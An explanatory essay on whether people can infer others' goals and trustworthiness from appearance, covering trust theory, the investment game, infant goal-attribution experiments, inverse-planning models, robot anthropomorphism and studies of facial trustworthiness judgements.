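# Can shared goals be inferred from appearance? Looks, goals and trust between people and intelligent machines

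## What it means to infer shared goals from appearance

People judge what others want partly from how they look. They use face, posture and tone of voice to decide whom to ask for directions and whom to distrust, before anyone's actions have shown what they want. People now judge machines this way too, because engineers build some of them with faces, voices and friendly manners. Philosophers study the underlying inference as the problem of other minds. Economists measure its results in money, and roboticists have encountered it in the uncanny valley, the proposed drop in liking for things that look almost but not quite human.

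Suppose a stranger at a station smiles at a traveller with a heavy suitcase and offers to carry it up the stairs. The next day, a humanoid robot at the same station smiles and makes the same offer in a similar voice. Each time, the traveller must decide whether to hand over the suitcase with little to go on except appearance. The stranger may intend to help or to steal the suitcase, while the robot smiles because a designer made it that way. How much can the traveller infer about the goals of either from their looks?

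### Goals, values and preferences

The word "want" can refer to a value, a goal or a preference. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) separates these three levels, drawing on *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 research articles. A value is a lasting priority that guides an agent across situations, such as honesty or thrift. A goal is a concrete outcome that the agent pursues in one situation to serve one or more values, such as getting this suitcase up these stairs. A preference ranks the available options given those goals and values, such as the lift over the staircase.

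Observers see behaviour, so they can infer goals more easily than values, and they cannot always infer the values from the goals. Hegemann and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that handles a teacher's mail. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The teacher has turned down such requests before, so the assistant politely refuses in the teacher's name. Although it had all the precedents, the assistant got the teacher's priorities wrong. The teacher would have said yes, because in a case this serious care for the student outweighs the rule. Users have no access to a system's internal objectives, so the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, a questionnaire that Hegemann and colleagues built, measures only how far users believe that a system's values, goals and preferences match their own.

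Knowing an agent's goal also does not settle whether that goal is compatible with one's own. Two passengers who both want the last free seat have the same goal, but only one can sit there. A baker and a customer want different things, and a sale suits them both. In the sense that matters for trust, two agents have shared goals when they want the same or compatible outcomes, so that one's success does not leave the other worse off. The traveller therefore has to find out what the stranger is trying to do and whether the traveller would be content with the outcome. The stranger's aim is hard to see on the stairs, where a porter and a thief look alike because both are trying to get the suitcase to the top.

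### Trusting a person and trusting a ladder

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something important to the truster, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. They trace trust to three judgements about the other party. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. Serious doubt about any one of these can undermine trust. In their example, a kind mentor who does not understand the company can wreck a junior colleague's career, while a skilled and upright mentor with no attachment to the junior may pass on a confided mistake because the company would benefit.

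Evidence about ability, integrity and benevolence arrives at different times. Ability often shows in a licence, a test or the work itself, and third parties can report on integrity. Mayer and colleagues point out that there is little information about benevolence until the two parties have dealt with each other. They conclude that integrity matters most early in a working relationship and that benevolence becomes more important later. The traveller cannot wait that long and has no colleague to ask. People in this position rely on looks, mostly to try to judge benevolence. Looks are a more dependable guide to ability, because the shoulders the traveller can see are the ones that will lift the case. A smile has no such physical connection to what the person plans to do at the top of the stairs.

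Trust is also distinct from prediction and cooperation. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is perfectly predictable, which is why nobody brings any. People can cooperate without trust if somebody stands ready to punish cheating, or if the other side clearly has its own motives for doing what they want. So if the traveller could see that the stranger's goals were compatible, there would be little left to trust, because trust concerns what the traveller cannot see.

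Not everything that people call trust involves a judgement about goals. A post on the philosophy blog iCog contrasts trusting a brother to repay a loan with trusting a ladder to hold. Trust in the ladder depends on its physical condition, such as whether it has loose rungs or rot, while trust in the brother includes the belief that he could keep the money and will choose not to. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition", which excludes ladders. Philosophers have not agreed on where to draw the line between trust and mere reliance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

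The station robot could receive either kind. A traveller who hands over the case because the robot has carried thousands of others without dropping one is treating it like a ladder. A traveller who does so because the robot seems kind is anthropomorphising it, which means attributing human mental states or traits to something that is not human. This doesn't mean people should treat all machines as ladders. Unlike a ladder, which does one thing, a machine that selects among many actions, some of them in circumstances nobody tested, can steer towards outcomes its user would reject. It can have goals in this thin sense without feeling anything, so the traveller's question about the robot makes sense.

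Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose. This definition fits both people and machines, and *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust* (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) adopts it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the agent is. Walker and colleagues asked three engineers how reliably their automated car would handle nine traffic situations, then put 62 people through the same situations in a driving simulator and asked how sure they were that the car would cope. Users trusted the car less than the engineers did in three situations, more in two, and about as much in four. Because the car was still in development, the study used the engineers' ratings in place of its true reliability.

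### The investment game

Economists most often use the investment game to find out how people will act, since questionnaires record only what people say about trust. The game comes from an experiment in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two anonymous players start with $10 each. Player A decides how much to send to player B, and the experimenter triples that amount. B then decides how much to give back, and the game ends. Suppose A sends $6. B receives $18 and holds $28. If B returns $9, A finishes with $13 and B with $19, so both have gained. If B returns nothing, A finishes with $4 and B keeps the $28.

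If both players care only about money, player B will return nothing, so player A, expecting this, will send nothing, and both will keep their initial $10. Most people did not behave this way. According to EconPort's handbook summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 A players sent money, and five sent all $10. The average across all 32 was $5.16. Of the 28 B players whose partner had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and twelve returned more than their partner had sent. On average, A players ended up about fifty cents worse off for having sent money. Ortmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2000 with similar results, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

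Berg and colleagues designed the game to exclude reputation, contracts and punishment, so A can rely only on B's goals. B might want to treat A fairly or might only want money for B, and A cannot see B or tell which is true. If the experimenter first shows B's face to A, the change in how much A sends measures how much A relies on the face as evidence of B's goals, and how much B returns shows whether A was right.

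The amount sent, however, reflects more than trust. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that players who saw the game only as an investment would keep making bad investments, since the average return across many studies is around zero. Some of the money is probably sent out of kindness. The point of the iCog post is that the amount is even more ambiguous when the partner is a machine, because a person may send money to a robot expecting it to work reliably, as they would expect of a ladder, without ascribing any intentions to it.

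### The argument from analogy

The traditional reason for treating a face as evidence of an aim is the argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes a classic statement of it by John Stuart Mill, from 1865. The argument is that other people have bodies like mine and behave in ways that, in my own case, I know come from feelings, so they have feelings too. The same reasoning extends to aims. When I smile and reach for somebody's bag, I mean to help, so a person who smiles and reaches for my bag means to help too.

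Critics have objected that nobody can ever check the conclusion, and that the argument generalises from a single case. The second objection has had more influence, although Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, replies that analogies can be well suited to reasoning from one instance. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, shows why the number of cases does not determine whether such an inference is sound. A man who has a navel may sensibly conclude that other people have navels, but if he owns a purple bow tie, he would be silly to conclude that other people own one. Both inferences start from a single case, but only the first has a background assumption that justifies extending it to other people. Without such an assumption, Sober argues, the fact that I have a certain mental state when I behave in a certain way is no reason at all to think that you have it when you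 behave the same way.

The argument from analogy depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that the same causes produced both the body and the aims in each case. Sober supplies this assumption from evolutionary biology. Suppose two species show the same behaviour, and either of two inner mechanisms could produce it. If both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, one evolutionary change is enough to explain it, provided that both have the same mechanism. Different mechanisms would take at least two changes, so the hypothesis that the mechanism is the same is simpler. If the behaviour evolved separately in the two lineages, there were two changes whatever the mechanisms are, and that hypothesis is no longer simpler. This is why nobody should explain "slave-making" in social insects by the motives of human slave-owners.

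The assumption is about as safe as it can be between two human beings, who have a common ancestry, similar nervous systems and often a similar upbringing. It supports the traveller's belief that the stranger also gets hungry, tired and short of money, and so has similar kinds of goals. But the traveller also needs to know whether those goals are compatible with the traveller's own, and similarity doesn't establish that. It can even cause conflict, since two people who are both short of money may want the same suitcase.

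With the robot, the assumption fails earlier. One group of people shapes its face, and another programs or trains the software that selects its actions. The manufacturer can fit the same face to a machine that carries luggage and to one that sells insurance, and an overnight update can change what the robot pursues without changing its face. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, describe the general pattern. When a human says "hello", it normally indicates an intention to greet. A toy says "hello" when a child switches it on because its makers copied the human signal for an audience that takes it to mean what it means in humans, which explains the sound without any intention to greet. They make the same point about a support agent who turns out to be a chatbot, whose cheerfulness is no longer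 much reason to think that anyone is pleased to help.

Their argument is about consciousness, but it applies equally to aims. They acknowledge that mimicry does not prove the trait is missing, since a mimic might have it anyway, or might acquire it as the easiest way to keep up the act. But mimicry does mean that we can no longer infer the trait from the sign and need other evidence instead.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) takes the opposite side. It argues that everyday confidence in other people's minds rests only on behaviour and interaction, so consistency requires the same confidence in a machine whose behaviour nobody could tell from a person's. Schwitzgebel and Pober would reject the premise because they count how something came to exist as separate evidence. Their view seems better, since people do know something about where other people come from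 and rely on it without noticing. Even if the mimicry argument is right, it concerns a machine that has passed every test of prolonged interaction, so it offers little support to a traveller who has seen a smile and heard one sentence.

### When a cue is informative

A cue is a perceptible feature from which people infer something they cannot see. Sober (2017), in *Darwin's phylogenetic reasoning*, uses the law of likelihood, which gives a test for whether a cue is informative. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. A smile, however warm, is evidence of shared goals only if agents with shared goals smile more often than agents without them.

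Bayes' rule adds the amount. In its odds form it reads:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (probability of the cue given shared goals ÷ probability of the cue given conflicting goals)

Suppose a traveller meets one of 100 agents, of whom 50 share the traveller's goals and 50 do not. Before the traveller sees any cue, the odds of shared goals are 1 to 1. This is close to what first players faced in the 1995 experiment, where as many partners kept nearly everything as paid back a profit. Suppose also that 80% of the agents with shared goals carry some cue, and 40% of the others do. The ratio of these two rates is 2, so seeing the cue changes the odds to 2 to 1 and raises the probability of shared goals from 50% to 67%. Counting the agents gives the same answer, because 40 with shared goals and 20 without them carry the cue, and 40 out of 60 is 67%.

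That is a useful but modest cue, because a third of the agents who have it are still working against the traveller. The probability also depends on how common shared goals are to begin with. If only one agent in ten shares the traveller's goals, the same cue raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

Copying makes the cue less informative, even though the cue may look exactly as it did before. Once the agents with conflicting goals notice that the cue benefits them, some of those who lacked it will acquire it. If half of them do, 70% of the agents with conflicting goals now carry the cue, the ratio falls to 1.14, and the probability of shared goals after seeing it is 53%. If all agents can copy the cue equally well, so that it is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

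A smiling stranger falls somewhere along this range. People can fake a smile, but some do it badly and some do not bother, and a lifetime among people gives the traveller a rough idea of the ratio. The traveller has no such experience of robots, and if manufacturers put the same smile on every model, the ratio is 1. A robot's face would carry information only if something tied it to the robot's aims, such as a display driven by the same software that selects the actions, or a penalty heavy enough to stop companies from putting a friendly face on a machine that works against its user.

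## Infants watching hands and machines

An agent can smile whatever its goal is. Movement is harder to separate from goals, because an agent usually has to move to get what it wants. People infer goals from movement even when they can't see a face or body. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moved at different speeds. The only other figure was a rectangle, part of which could open and close. Most viewers described the shapes as human beings and the film as a connected story, according to *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*.

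The shapes had no human features, so the viewers must have got their story from the movement. The story was false, because the shapes wanted nothing and moved as Heider and Simmel had animated them. Adults have spent years watching people, so the film cannot show whether they learned to see goals in movement or always did. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, babies a few days old already prefer to look at shapes that start moving on their own or change speed, but this preference does not show that they think the shapes want something.

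### Woodward's reaching experiment

Infants cannot say what they think a hand is trying to do, so researchers measure how long they look. Infants look less and less at an event they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Researchers then show them two variations of the event. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that if infants look longer at one variation, they can tell the two apart, and researchers usually conclude that the one they looked at longer broke an expectation.

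The psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method in a 1998 experiment, which *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes step by step. An infant faces two toys side by side. A hand reaches out, grasps one and holds it until the trial ends. The hand takes the same toy on every trial until the infant's looking time drops to a set level. The experimenter then swaps the toys, and the hand either follows its old path to the toy it has not touched before or takes a new path to the old toy. An infant who remembered only how the arm moved should look longer when the path is new, while an infant who thought the hand was after a particular toy should look longer when the toy is new. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the toy was new, and so did five-month-olds, though less clearly.

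Woodward also had an inanimate object about the size of the arm, instead of a hand, reach out and touch the toy. Nine-month-olds who watched it showed no such preference. Six-month-olds showed the preference after watching a human hand, but not after watching an object whose moving digits grasped the toy. Appearance could explain why the infants treated the hand as having a goal and the object as having none, but familiarity explains the result equally well, since babies see hands all day and almost never see an inanimate object pick up a toy.

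### A person, a robot and a box

A humanoid robot helps to separate those two explanations, because it is shaped roughly like a person but few infants have ever met one. In 2005 Kamewari and colleagues showed infants aged six and a half months a person, a humanoid robot or a moving box going round an obstacle to reach a goal. They then removed the obstacle, so an agent that wanted to reach the goal would go straight to it. Infants looked longer when the person or the robot kept making the detour, as if they had expected it to take the direct path. They did not look longer when the box kept making the detour.

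A human-like shape therefore seemed to be enough for infants to attribute a goal, even to an unfamiliar machine, but a box did not. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), Csibra tested the box again, varying its approach slightly from trial to trial while keeping its routes efficient. Infants of the same age then attributed a goal to it. Csibra concluded that variable behaviour is the most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed agent. Something that reaches the same place by several routes is more likely to be steering itself there than something that always takes the same route, which may just be guided by its surroundings, like a marble in a groove.

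Luo and Baillargeon had already found something similar with younger infants. *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* tested whether infants first learn about goals from people and then extend the idea to other things, or whether certain features, such as starting to move unaided, lead them to attribute goals to any object. On the first account, the youngest infants should attribute goals only to people. Five-month-olds, the youngest infants then known to attribute goals to people, also attributed one to the box, as the second account predicts. Researchers now deliberately build such cues into their displays. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026), a gloved hand collects several toy blocks by varied routes and lines them up, because repetition, varied routes and a visible effect all help infants see a goal.

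Infants respond less fully to a robot's gaze than to its actions. According to *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of studies with infants and toddlers, 12-month-olds follow a robot's gaze but do not expect an object to appear where it is looking, as they do with a person. At 17 months, they follow a person's gaze more often than a robot's. Toddlers are better at working out what a robot is referring to if it also speaks or if they have seen it socialise with adults. Infants probably respond more fully to actions because the result of a reach shows its goal. Turning the head has no such result, so an infant can learn from it only by supposing that somebody is seeing something. Eighteen-month-olds make a similar distinction when they copy others. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, they re-enact what a person was trying to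 do but do not do the same for a machine.

Infants may not recognise a machine that looks human as a machine. *Infant discrimination of humanoid robots* compared how long infants of 6 to 14 months looked at a woman, an android built to resemble a person, and a mechanical-looking robot of similar size and movement. They looked longest at the mechanical robot and equally long at the other two. The paper's interpretation is that the infants could not tell the android from the woman, but they may have noticed a difference and found both equally interesting.

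### Sticky mittens

Infants begin to reach skilfully at about the age when they begin to treat other people's reaches as aimed at objects. This might be a coincidence of development, so Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, gave early experience of reaching to three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach well. In a version of Woodward's test, 16 infants of that age had looked about equally long at the new toy and the new path.

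The experiment had 30 infants of this age. Each wore mittens with Velcro on the palms and sat for 200 seconds in front of a ball and a teddy bear that stuck to the mittens, so the infant could pick up a toy by batting at it. Half did this before watching a mittened hand in Woodward's test, and half did it afterwards. Of the 15 who used the mittens first, 11 looked longer at the new toy than at the new path, compared with 4 of the 15 who watched first. Among those who used the mittens first, infants who had spent more time looking at a toy while touching it responded more strongly to the change of toy (a correlation of 0.57). Time spent only looking at the toys had no clear relation to this response.

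Three minutes of success with a teddy bear thus changed how infants saw another person's hand. But the infants had also watched a mitten pick up toys, and watching alone may have been enough. Biro and Leslie tested this in 2007 by showing infants a Velcro-tipped rod that touched and lifted toys, and got the same basic effect without any action by the infants. But Gerson and Woodward, in *Learning from their own actions*, compared 30 three-month-olds who used the mittens with 30 who only observed, and found that only using the mittens helped. The benefit did not carry over to a new context.

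van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed the research and counted six studies, each with its own sample of infants, in which the training changed how infants perceived other people's actions. Strangely, they found only weak evidence that it improves the infants' own reaching, which was its original purpose. They consider the effect on perception well supported and its mechanism unknown.

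Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that three-month-olds can infer the goal of a reach without having reached for anything themselves. Woodward's test is ambiguous for infants this young. Before the swap, the hand always goes to the same toy in the same place, and an infant who does not yet know that people usually want things more than places cannot tell which matters. When Woo and colleagues instead showed a person reaching for one toy wherever it was, or for one place whatever was there, infants worked out which the person was after. This suggests that reaching experience gives infants a better idea of which goals are likely, but that they can infer goals without it.

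### Blindfolds

Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, looked for a case in which the infants' own experience looks nothing like what they later see. A blindfold fits because the wearer sees darkness while an onlooker sees a partly covered face. A mitten, by contrast, looks much the same on one's own hand as on somebody else's.

The first experiment tested 96 infants aged 12 months. Infants of that age usually look where a blindfolded adult is facing, as though she could see through the cloth. One group of 32 played a game in which an experimenter repeatedly raised an opaque black cloth between the infant and a toy. For a second group the cloth had a window cut in it, and a third group played with the cloth flat on the table. The experimenter then put on an opaque blindfold and turned her head towards one of two objects. She did this four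 times. Infants scored a point if they looked first at the object she was facing and lost a point if they looked first at the other one, so scores could run from −4 to 4. The first group averaged 0.12, compared with 0.69 for the window group and 0.56 for the third group.

The second experiment gave infants the opposite experience. By 18 months, infants have normally stopped following a blindfolded adult. Meltzoff and Brooks gave 24 infants of this age a trick cloth that looked opaque but was easy to see through up close. Another 24 had an ordinary opaque cloth, and 24 more only saw the cloth lying flat. When the adult put on her blindfold, infants who had used the trick cloth averaged 1.04, while the other groups averaged 0.12 and 0.33. The differences are small on a scale that runs to 4, but infants drew opposite conclusions about the adult depending on their own experience.

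The adult's blindfold was opaque in both experiments, so the 12-month-olds who stopped following her were right that she could not see, as their own experience had taught them. The 18-month-olds who started following her were wrong. They had generalised from their own see-through cloth to an opaque one, and could not have told the two apart by appearance.

### "Like me" or efficient?

Meltzoff's explanation is the "like me" hypothesis, which holds that infants recognise that other people act as they do, and use what they know of their own actions and experiences to interpret the same behaviour in others. This is close to the argument from analogy, but it describes how children develop. Meltzoff's main evidence for the first step is imitation, since an infant who copies an act must somehow match a movement it sees to a movement it can make. Infants also notice when an adult is copying them.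 They can learn in the other direction too, by picking up new acts from watching others.

Csibra and Gergely, the hypothesis's main rivals, start from the situation instead of the self. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) they argue that one-year-olds relate an action to its outcome and the physical constraints, assuming that the action achieves its goal by the most efficient means available, and that they can do this without any notion of a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes an experiment in which infants repeatedly saw a small circle approach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, although the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. A sceptic can still say that infants merely find pointless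 detours odd, without thinking that the circle had a reason for its earlier jumps.

The efficiency account easily explains the results with the circle and the two boxes. The "like me" hypothesis does not, because these shapes are not like infants. The blindfold results favour Meltzoff, since the adult did the same thing in front of all the infants, who differed only in what they had experienced. Woodward's results are harder to assign to either account. Csibra could say that her inanimate object never varied its approach and so gave infants no reason to see a goal. But the hand did not vary its approach either, and infants still saw a goal, probably because they already knew what hands are for. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, call this the "narrow scope" view, on which infants of six and nine months see goals only in highly familiar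 actions such as grasping. The results with the boxes rule this view out as a complete account.

Research with the mittens suggests a way to combine the two. As van den Berg and Gredebäck report, Skerry and colleagues showed infants a person reaching over an obstacle, then removed the obstacle. Only infants who had trained with sticky mittens distinguished a direct reach from a needlessly curved one. Skerry and colleagues think that infants expect efficiency from the start but cannot apply this expectation to reaching until they learn what a reach is for by reaching themselves. Liu and colleagues later found the same sensitivity in infants with no training, though a pooled analysis of both sets of experiments showed a larger effect with training. Infants seem to reason from an expectation of efficiency and to learn some of the facts they need from experience, such as what hands do and whether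 a blindfold blocks the view.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the efficiency account into mathematics. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer can run the process backwards, from what an agent did to the goal that would have made it sensible. Bayes' rule gives the form:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

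Here the action takes the place of the cue. The middle term is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way in these surroundings, and the last term, the prior, is the probability of the goal before the action is observed. Real agents are not perfectly efficient, so Baker and colleagues assume an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal starting with that action. An agent with a high β nearly always takes the best route, and one with a β of zero moves at random.

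Suppose a robot is carrying a traveller's suitcase and comes to a fork. The platform (A) is three paces to the left and the exit (B) three paces to the right. If it wants to reach the platform, a step to the left begins a journey of three paces, worth −3. A step to the right costs one pace, another to come back and then the three, so it is worth −5. If the robot wants the exit, the values are the other way round. With β = 1, the chance that a robot heading for the platform steps left is

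exp(−3) ÷ (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) = 0.88

and the chance that a robot heading for the exit does so is 0.12. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one step to the left makes the platform 88% likely. At the next step the values have changed, but the gap between the better and the worse choice is still 2, so the odds multiply by the same factor of about 7.4. Two steps to the left make the platform 98% likely.

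Baker and colleagues compared models of this kind with the judgements of 16 people, who watched a small circle move through mazes containing three marked goals. They told the participants that each circle was a member of an intelligent alien species. In each of 99 displays, the animation paused partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the circle went round a wall rather than through a gap in it, people gave a low rating to the goal that the gap led to, since an agent going there would have used the shortcut. The best model in this experiment allowed the circle to change its goal along the way. It predicted people's ratings very accurately, and better than a simple rule that the goal is whatever the circle last moved towards.

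Appearance can affect this calculation through the prior. A traveller who dislikes the look of the robot might start out thinking it only 10% likely to be heading for the platform. One step to the left raises this to 45%, a second to 86% and a third to 98%. A bad first impression fades quickly when the robot's movements distinguish one goal from the other, but it persists indefinitely when they don't, as on the stairs, which a porter and a thief would both climb.

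It can also enter through the abilities the observer assumes. Suppose the way to the right has steps, and the only step-free route to the exit starts on the left. A robot that cannot climb will go left whichever goal it has, so its first move gives no information about its goal and the probability stays at 50%. An observer who sees legs and assumes the robot can climb will wrongly conclude that the platform is 88% likely to be the goal. The 18-month-olds with the trick blindfold made a similar mistake about what the adult could see. The assumed β matters too. An observer who thinks the robot is clumsy and sets β at 0.25 should reach only 62% from the same move.

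An observer can know where the robot is going without knowing how its goal relates to the traveller's. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to several agents, so that one agent's goal can be to help or obstruct another. An observer who watches one agent try to get up a hill and another push it can ask which goal would explain the push. This method comes closest to inferring shared goals from behaviour, but it requires the observer to see the two agents interact.

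### Explanations people expect from a robot

Adults also use ideas about a machine's mind when they interpret its actions, and its looks affect those ideas slightly. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, December 2025) reports an online experiment with 180 adults in Britain. Each saw a picture of one of three robots, described as an autonomous household helper. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scores about 10 out of 100 for human-likeness in a standard database of robot images. Nao, a humanoid, scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scores 97. Participants read descriptions of ten household actions, such as suggesting a café, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each.

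Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, desire, feel or choose. This was true of 64% of explanations for Toyota's robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human-likeness was weak (ρ = 0.176), and they did not correct for their many comparisons. The high share for Toyota's robot, a gripper on a stand, is more striking than the rise. Perhaps it was high because the introduction had already described the robot as acting on its own.

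The coding also matters because "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire, though even a machine without feelings can have that goal. Explanations by desire did not become measurably more common as the robots looked more human, and only four of the 1,800 explanations mentioned a feeling. People explained the behaviour of Toyota's robot more often in terms of sensors and scanning, and they were less likely to expect the more human-like robots to say that a user had told them to do something. Only one robot represented each level of human-likeness, so Nadine's other peculiarities could have contributed to these differences. When participants described the robots in their own words, 14 of the descriptions of Nadine were terms such as "eerie" or "unsettling", compared with three for each of the other two robots.

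## Human faces in trust experiments

A traveller who can't tell a porter from a thief by their movements can still look at the stranger's face. A human face seems a better guide than a robot's, since the person who smiles also decides what to do with the suitcase. Experimenters can test whether faces reveal how people will behave by photographing people who have played the investment game and asking strangers to guess which of them returned the money.

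### First impressions

In 2006 the psychologists Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people strangers' faces for as little as a tenth of a second. The viewers' judgements of how trustworthy the faces looked closely matched those of other people who had no time limit. A longer look mainly made people more confident in their judgements.

Observers tend to find the same facial features trustworthy, but Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) note in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* that impressions of the same person differ substantially between observers and contexts. Christopher Olivola, a marketing scholar who studies how faces bias decisions, argues that impressions also differ between photographs of the same person. If a stranger looks honest in one photograph and shifty in another, at least one of the photographs is misleading.

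People nevertheless act on such impressions. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012), players who had only a partner's face to go on gave 42% more money to partners with trustworthy-looking faces than to the others. Sutherland and Young (2022) report that, outside the laboratory, facial impressions predict what people buy and whom they lend to online.

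### Guessing who returned the money

The best-known evidence that such impressions are accurate comes from *The modular nature of trustworthiness detection* (2013), in which Bonnefon, Astrid Hopfensitz and Wim De Neys report five trust-game studies. Players saw photographs of people who had either repaid or betrayed an earlier partner's trust, and they sent money more often to those who had repaid it. More intelligent players did no better than others. Players did worse when the photographs included hair and clothing, although most of them preferred such photographs. Bonnefon proposes that people detect trustworthiness automatically and cannot inspect the process, while hair and clothing lead them to rely on conscious judgement, which is less accurate. In *Split-second trustworthiness detection from faces in an economic game* (2017), the same team varied how long players saw the photograph.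 Players did better than chance after a tenth of a second, but not after a thirtieth.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, supporters of the view that people can judge trustworthiness from faces put accuracy at about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the studies also used the same photographs, and some deliberately reused the faces that earlier players had judged most accurately. Reusing faces this way is reasonable for studying how detection works, but it cannot show how often people are right about faces in general. The conditions for success also varied between studies. Bonnefon's players were more accurate about women, and only when the photographs showed just the face. Another team found that people were accurate only about men, in photographs that included features such as hair.

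Jaeger and colleagues therefore used new faces. In their version of the game, both players start with 12 Swiss francs, and the first player sends either 10 francs, which become 30, or nothing. Thirty-one people from the University of Zurich's participant pool played second for five rounds, each time saying how much they would return if they received the money. The researchers used each player's average as the measure of trustworthiness. They photographed these players with neutral expressions and cropped out their hair and earrings. Another 131 students then played first, once with each of the 31 faces, and one randomly chosen round determined everyone's pay.

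These partners were a bad investment, returning 6.78 francs on average, and nine of them never returned anything. Their looks still had a large effect on who received money. For 75 of the first players, the researchers had shifted the shape of each face by 30% towards a computer-generated face that looks either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The odds of sending the money were 2.7 times as high for the trustworthy-looking version, although the person in the photograph would have returned the same sum either way.

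The other 56 players saw the original faces, and their choices were almost unrelated to how their partners behaved. If a partner's average return was one standard deviation higher, the odds of sending that partner money were only 1.05 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.23). Jaeger and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which applies the law of likelihood to two statistical models. The data were about 34 times as likely under a model in which the partners' real trustworthiness made no difference as under one in which it did.

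Players earned 257 francs on average, counting only the 10 francs at stake in each of the 31 rounds. They would have earned about 260 by tossing a coin, 210 by trusting everybody and 310 by trusting nobody. In a second study, 266 students earned more the more accurately they predicted each partner's returns. They couldn't predict the returns either, whether or not the photographs were cropped.

However, all these results depend on the same 31 faces. Even if looks and conduct were unrelated, their correlation in a random sample of 31 people would typically differ from zero by about 0.18. So the experiments are evidence against a strong link, but distinguishing a weak link from none would require many more faces.

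### A weak signal

Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the results of many studies. Across faces, they found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. To turn this into guesses, suppose an observer sees many faces and says that each person is either more or less trustworthy than the median, depending on whether the face looks more or less trustworthy than the median. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the share of correct guesses is

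½ + arcsin(0.14) ÷ π = 0.545

An observer would therefore get 54 or 55 out of every hundred guesses right, compared with 50 by chance. This is close to the 55% reported by those who defend the accuracy of such guesses, so the two sides disagree more about whether the effect matters than about its size.

Foo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.27 in a second analysis, which tested whether observers do better than chance. This figure does not translate into guesses in the same way, so it is less impressive than it looks. If every observer in a large group got 51 guesses right out of a hundred, the group would beat chance very consistently, but each member would have learned almost nothing. Observers in this analysis judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness better than honesty or financial reciprocity, and the traveller with the suitcase needs to judge honesty.

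Foo and colleagues concluded that accuracy this modest is unlikely to be useful in practice. Defenders reply that a weak signal can be worth having if it takes no effort to get. Siddique and colleagues, who study how children come to judge faces, argue that the speed of first impressions may outweigh the disadvantage of getting many of them wrong, as long as they contain a little truth.

Whether this is right depends on the stakes. Suppose half the partners in the Zurich game returned 20 of the 30 francs and the other half returned nothing. A player who sent money would gain or lose 10 francs, so trusting everyone would earn nothing on average. A player who trusted only the more trustworthy-looking half would choose an honest partner 54.5% of the time and earn about 0.90 francs per partner trusted. But if the honest partners returned only 15 francs, the player would gain 5 francs or lose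 10. The same strategy would lose about 1.80 francs per partner trusted, and the player would do better to trust nobody. Judging by faces helps only when the decision is already close. Otherwise, knowing how honest people usually are in this situation matters far more, as it did in Zurich.

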